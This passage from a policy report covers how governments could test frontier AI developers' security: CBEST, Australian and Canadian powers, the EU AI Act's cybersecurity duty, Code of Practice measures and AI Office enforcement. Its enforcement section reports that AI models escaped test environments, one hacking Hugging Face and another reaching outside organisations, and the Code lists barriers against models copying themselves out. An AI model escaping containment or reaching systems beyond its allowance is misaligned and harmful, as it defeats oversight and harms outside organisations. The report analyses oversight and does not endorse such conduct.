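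The timetable is slow. If the Bill became law in December 2026, the Office would have until December 2027 to open and until December 2029 to choose the first companies to audit. Lord Birt would also bar software suppliers that sell audit services from a register of suppliers to essential services. A similar rule would stop Microsoft or Google from testing a rival AI developer.

By contrast, an amendment from Lord Clement-Jones would have regulators presume that a company had met a security duty if it held a recognised certificate covering the same matter, such as ISO 27001 or the NCSC-backed Cyber Essentials Plus. Those are sensible standards for ordinary businesses, but neither shows that a company could stop a foreign intelligence service. A regulator could overturn the presumption only if it had reasonable grounds to think that the company's security was inadequate.

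### CBEST as a model

The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014 because ordinary penetration tests did not reveal how banks would cope with a determined, well-informed attacker. A regulator asks a bank or other important financial firm to take part. The firm hires two kinds of accredited specialist, one to study who might attack it and the other to attack its live systems. Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the test.

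The NCSC mainly comments on the threat intelligence and does not run the attack. Its comments can stop a private firm from planning around outdated information about the attacker. CREST, an industry body, accredits the specialists.

CBEST has no pass mark. After the test, the firm agrees a repair plan with its supervisors, who check on progress. Few banks would treat the request as optional, because they need the supervisors' authorisation to operate and the supervisors can order an expert review at the bank's expense.

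| Stage | How CBEST works | What would have to change for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A financial regulator asks for the test | Parliament would have to choose a regulator and give it power over developers |
| Scope | Systems behind important financial services | Weights, training code, research staff, and links to cloud companies |
| Threat intelligence | A private firm writes it and the NCSC can comment | The NCSC would have to contribute more, since much of what is known about state attacks is secret |
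| Attack | An accredited private firm | Testers would need cloud and AI skills, and probably security clearances |
| Follow-up | Supervisors track the repairs | The regulator would need power to set deadlines and order a retest |

CBEST is attractive mainly because it needs few government testers, the scarcest resource in the American proposals. Under a British scheme based on it, the developer would pay for the attackers, and the NCSC could use its own specialists mainly to review the plan. AISI could help choose targets, because its staff know how developers train and store models.

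The drawback is that such tests are less realistic, since private testers lack GCHQ's secret tools and its experience of operations against foreign states. A CBEST-style test could provide good evidence about SL3 and, with enough help from the NCSC, perhaps some evidence about SL4, but none about SL5.

The Bank of England's published summaries of CBEST results, which do not name firms, have repeatedly described weak passwords, staff with more access than they need, unpatched systems, poor monitoring and employees who fall for deceptive messages. CISA found several of the same faults in its American exercises. It is discouraging that these faults persist in an industry that regulators have tested for over a decade, but each summary covers a different group of firms, so the summaries cannot show whether a particular bank improved.

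Ofcom is the obvious candidate to run such a scheme. It already has TBEST, a telecoms version of CBEST, and would become the regulator for data centres. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 also allows Ofcom to order a phone or internet company to test its network or let someone else test it. Parliament could copy that power into a law on frontier AI. But Ofcom has little experience of AI research, so it would depend heavily on AISI and the NCSC.

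### British law and American companies

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States and probably keep most copies of their weights there. A British regulator could send Anthropic or OpenAI a demand about servers in Texas but would struggle to enforce it. British testers could not legally attack those servers without permission, because the American law against hacking exempts US intelligence agencies but not foreign ones.

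Google DeepMind is the main exception, since it has its headquarters in London. A regulator could examine its offices and interview its staff. But Google's American parent company, Alphabet, owns DeepMind, and testing the computers that train its models would require cooperation from Google engineers and probably from staff at sites in several countries.

American companies also have research staff in London, and some may run their models in British data centres to serve customers faster. Each site that runs a model needs a copy of its weights, so British inspectors could at least check how well the company protects that copy.

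Britain could try to use access to its market to press developers into taking a security test. Hospitals and energy companies could refuse to buy models from a developer that had not taken one, much as a regulator makes banks take part in CBEST. Developers might then release their models in Britain later, or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union. Smith blames regulation, but companies may also delay releases for commercial reasons. Britain also relies on early access to American models to find flaws in its own systems, so ministers would be reluctant to antagonise the companies.

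A joint test with the United States would avoid some of these problems. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, the two governments have agreed that AISI and CAISI should exchange staff and work on better ways to measure models. But that agreement concerns model evaluation. For a security test, the NCSC would be a more natural partner for the NSA, and the developer would still have to consent.

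### Australia and Canada

Australia has the strongest legal power among these allies. Under its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, a minister can declare an asset a "system of national significance". The Home Affairs Department can then order the owner to carry out a vulnerability assessment. If the owner does not or cannot comply, government officers may do the assessment themselves. These officers can include staff of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's equivalent of the NSA.

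The Act covers data storage and processing, so Australia could use this power on a data centre that held a copy of a frontier model. The power would be less useful against the developer itself, because no leading developer has its headquarters in Australia. The government keeps its list of these systems secret.

Australia's work on AI models is at an earlier stage. It was still setting up its AI Safety Institute in May 2026, when it signed an agreement with Britain to share information about AI risks and the best ways to test AI systems, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

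Canada relies on consent but gives its signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, a clearer route into private networks than the NSA has. The minister can designate a company's systems as important to the government. If the owner asks in writing, the minister can then authorise the agency to work inside them, subject to approval by an independent Intelligence Commissioner. This arrangement could suit Cohere, a Toronto-based AI developer. The agency does not normally name the companies it helps, so outsiders would be unlikely to know if Cohere had asked for help.

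## The European Union: the AI Act's cybersecurity duty and who checks it

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has required frontier developers to protect their models since August 2025. Neither the United States nor Britain has a comparable general law in force. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, and probably to the servers that run it. It has no clear power to test the rest of a company's network by attacking it, and no intelligence service of its own to explain how a foreign state would attack.

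### The duty and the models it covers

A single clause, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model". The Act does not define "adequate", but its preamble gives some guidance. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* extends the protection, where appropriate, to the model's entire life, mentions theft, leaks and unauthorised access, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

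The clause covers only general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold for the top tier in RAND's SAFE-AI design. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is located.

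The Act's cybersecurity duty applies less clearly to models that never reach the EU market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before release. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, which supports protecting a model early if it will later be released. But a model that a developer uses only for its own research, as Anthropic's Model 2 might be, could escape the duty altogether.

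Providers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, while those with models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the digital omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force a week earlier. It postponed the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not move the dates for general-purpose models, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) confirms.

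### The security part of the Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help providers show that they comply. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) partly specifies what "adequate" means.

Each signatory must set a "security goal" that specifies the attackers its defences should stop. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any others the company should expect given its models' abilities. An earlier draft set SL3 on RAND's scale as the minimum. The final wording is more flexible and lets a company argue that it need not plan for a foreign intelligence service.

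Anthropic, which signed the Code, would find that argument difficult to make because it has said that Mythos could attract well-resourced attackers. Its current protections also do not cover "sophisticated insiders". The Code does not specify how skilled an insider a company must be able to stop, so the AI Office will have to decide whether leaving them out is acceptable.

The chapter then lists measures for meeting the goal.

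| Area | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| Networks and accounts | Multifactor authentication, prompt patching, rules on removable drives |
| Stored weights | A register of every copy, strong encryption, alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
| Access to weights | Approval of each person and program, and limits on how fast data can leave |
| Insiders | Background checks, barriers that stop a model copying itself out, checks for tampering with training data |
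| Checking the defences | Outside security reviews, red-team tests of networks and buildings, rewards for people who report flaws |

A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

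The last row of the table comes close to the security assessment that American researchers propose, but the company hires the testers and decides how often "regular" and "frequent" tests take place, and no government body has to take part. The Code has stricter rules on independence for evaluations of the models themselves, but a company could meet those in full without anyone attacking its network. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models unless a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

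Signatories must give the AI Office some information that is not made public. They must submit their unredacted safety and security frameworks, and report any serious cybersecurity breach, including the loss of weights, within five days of learning that a model was involved. But they may redact their reports on individual models where national security law requires it, so an American developer that works with the NSA might have to withhold the findings that would most help the AI Office judge its defences.

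### Who signed, and what the others must show

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The leading Chinese developers did not sign either.

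A provider that refuses to sign the Code must still show the Commission that it protects its models adequately by other means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such providers compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and access. Meta, which refused to sign, therefore has to do much of the same paperwork but can argue for different controls.

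Signing the Code gives companies limited legal protection. The European Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But the European Parliament and Council stated in the omnibus that such codes do not create a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators need not assume a signatory obeys the law. The AI Office can still ask whether a signatory has done what it promised.

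### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it acts through the AI Office. Four powers matter for security.

| Power | What it could reveal or change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | Security plans, test reports, lists of people who can reach the weights | The company describes its own defences |
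| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | How the model and the servers that host it work in practice | The Act describes an evaluation of the model, not of the company |
| Request measures (Article 93) | Stronger safeguards, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | An order to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company must have acted intentionally or negligently |

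The fines avoid the weakness of RAND's revenue cap, because any company with a turnover below €500 million still faces a maximum fine of €15 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) also describes these fines.

The European Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, on terms set by its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Officials must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months, and check that the expert can protect secrets. The developer can object to the choice. Officials can recruit through an open call, through a public contract, or directly from the Act's scientific panel. Most of the panel's members work in academia, according to the Commission, so few are likely to have professional experience of breaking into company networks.

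### Whether these powers reach a company's network

The implementing regulation lets the Commission ask for more than the name "model evaluation" suggests, including a model's weights and source code, access to "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. An evaluation may also check compliance with the Act, including the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d). There is a good argument that an expert could test one insider attack by logging in with an ordinary researcher's permissions and trying to copy a file from the area that holds the weights.

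The argument is weaker for tests further removed from the model. Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and it is hard to describe a phishing email to the finance department, or a break-in at head office, as access to a model. The regulation also does not mention testers attacking systems. A developer ordered to open its servers would probably not have agreed to let testers exploit flaws in them, and its cloud provider would not have agreed to either the access or the testing.

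The Commission also cannot test a developer by surprise, because it must first set out the access it wants in a formal decision with a deadline. It can make the developer switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity. This helps keep test questions secret from the company, but it would ruin a red-team exercise and could hide a real intruder.

The omnibus created a power to inspect premises, but for a different purpose. To supervise the AI systems it is responsible for, the AI Office can send staff into a company's business premises in the EU, though not into a data centre in Texas, for example. They can copy records, question employees and seal rooms, with help from the police if necessary. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the systems covered include those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or group, such as a chatbot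 that runs on its maker's own model. Inspectors examining the chatbot at a Dublin office might find evidence that the underlying model is poorly protected, and the law lets the AI Office use such evidence for the purposes of the whole Act.

### ENISA, national agencies and the intelligence services

The EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) advises governments, helps them coordinate during large attacks and drafts certification schemes, but it cannot inspect or fine private companies. Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. That access could help ENISA find flaws in European software, but it would reveal little about how well Anthropic protects the model.

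National cyber agencies, such as Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI, have more practical experience. The 2022 NIS2 directive lets national authorities inspect, audit and scan important data centre and cloud companies, so they could examine a European data centre that holds a copy of a frontier model. The directive does not list AI developers as a sector, but a developer that sells access to its models over the internet might count as a cloud provider. European agencies can reach Mistral AI, which is based in Paris, more easily than its American rivals.

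Intelligence agencies have no role under the Act. The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act does not affect those powers. The EU also has no signals intelligence agency comparable to the NSA or GCHQ. A national service could warn a developer about a spy or brief the AI Office if its government agreed, but the Commission cannot order it to do either. The AI Office, which judges whether a developer's defences are adequate, may therefore know less about state attackers than the developer does, since American companies can get intelligence from the NSA.

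### From a tip-off to a fine

Suppose a Californian developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion sells a model in Europe and has signed the Code. It trains the model in Texas and keeps a copy in a rented Irish data centre. An engineer uses the AI Office's whistleblower tool to report that several hundred employees can copy the weights and that nobody checks the alerts.

The AI Office writes to the developer through the EU representative that foreign providers must appoint. It asks for the security goal, the register of copies, the list of people with access and the latest outside review. The scientific panel could also have started the process. Its formal alerts allow the Commission to request information and evaluate a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. If the developer does not reply, the Commission can send a second request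 and then fine it for failing to answer. The Commission can also fine the developer for a misleading reply.

Here the developer replies on time, with a policy that limits access to "authorised staff". The documents cannot show whether the engineer is right, so the Commission orders an evaluation and appoints a security specialist. Using an employee's level of access, the specialist copies a harmless marker file stored beside the weights in Texas, and no alarm goes off. If the developer had refused access, the Commission could have fined it but could not have forced entry.

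Officials then invite the company to talks. The company could offer to cut the access list to 30 people and monitor the alerts around the clock, and the Commission could make that promise binding. If the talks fail, the Commission opens formal proceedings and sends its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can see the documents the findings rely on. The fine could be as much as €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice could cancel, reduce or increase it.

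The procedure protects the company's rights well but does little to secure the weights while it is under way. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, but several hundred people in Texas could still copy the weights. The rules also do not require a retest after the repairs, so the Commission would have to write one into the company's commitments.

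### Enforcement since August 2026

Security was among the first subjects the AI Office raised. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies protected their models and physical infrastructure, above all against people or AI stealing a model. She did not name the recipients. Some developers received no such request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

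Attention soon shifted to the models that had escaped from test environments that summer. OpenAI's had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one of Anthropic's had gained access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

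In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One question was whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The answers should also help officials judge the defences against theft.

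Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. Their argument is strongest for a model that has never been on sale, and weaker for OpenAI's incident, because one of the models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the security duty would begin only after the period when a stolen model might be most valuable. The published accounts describe requests for information, but no fines for weak security or tests of a developer's network.

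### The AI Office's staff, and a larger part for cyber agencies

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). According to Pisonero Hernández, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety. On the estimate used earlier for the United States, a full red-team exercise at each of five developers every year would take roughly 40 testers. The AI Office has about that many people to cover all the dangers that advanced models pose, from biological weapons to loss of control, and most were presumably hired to study models. Its plans also seem to focus on models, since it asked for advice on "embedded evaluations" of them in the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

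Cyber agencies could fill part of the gap without a new law. The Commission could hire specialists from a national agency under a public contract, or ask ENISA to help write the security questions and read the answers. For AI systems, the omnibus already lets the AI Office appoint investigators from national authorities that agree to lend them. Extending that clause to general-purpose models would be a small change.

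Requiring AI developers to undergo test attacks would need legislation, and the EU has a precedent in finance. Since January 2025, a law called DORA has required the most important banks and other financial firms to undergo a realistic test attack on their live systems at least every three years. The tests are much like Britain's CBEST and can include the firms' technology suppliers. A similar clause in the AI Act would give the AI Office a report, paid for by the developer, on how the developer's defences performed.

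ENISA could instead draft a certification scheme for frontier developers, but that would probably be slow. A dispute over whether to exclude companies subject to foreign law delayed its cloud services scheme for years, and almost every frontier developer is American.

National agencies may not want an enforcement role. They depend on companies to call them after an attack, and a developer would hesitate to call an agency whose staff had helped to fine it. Developers could also object that an agency close to its government might pass on what it learned to that country's intelligence service or to a local competitor. The confidentiality rules for experts reduce this risk, but developers would have to trust each of the 27 member states to follow them. An American developer would more easily accept a small group of security-cleared testers who worked for the AI Office and were barred from reporting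 to their home agencies. But those testers could not freely draw on their governments' secrets, so some of the value of using national agencies would be lost.
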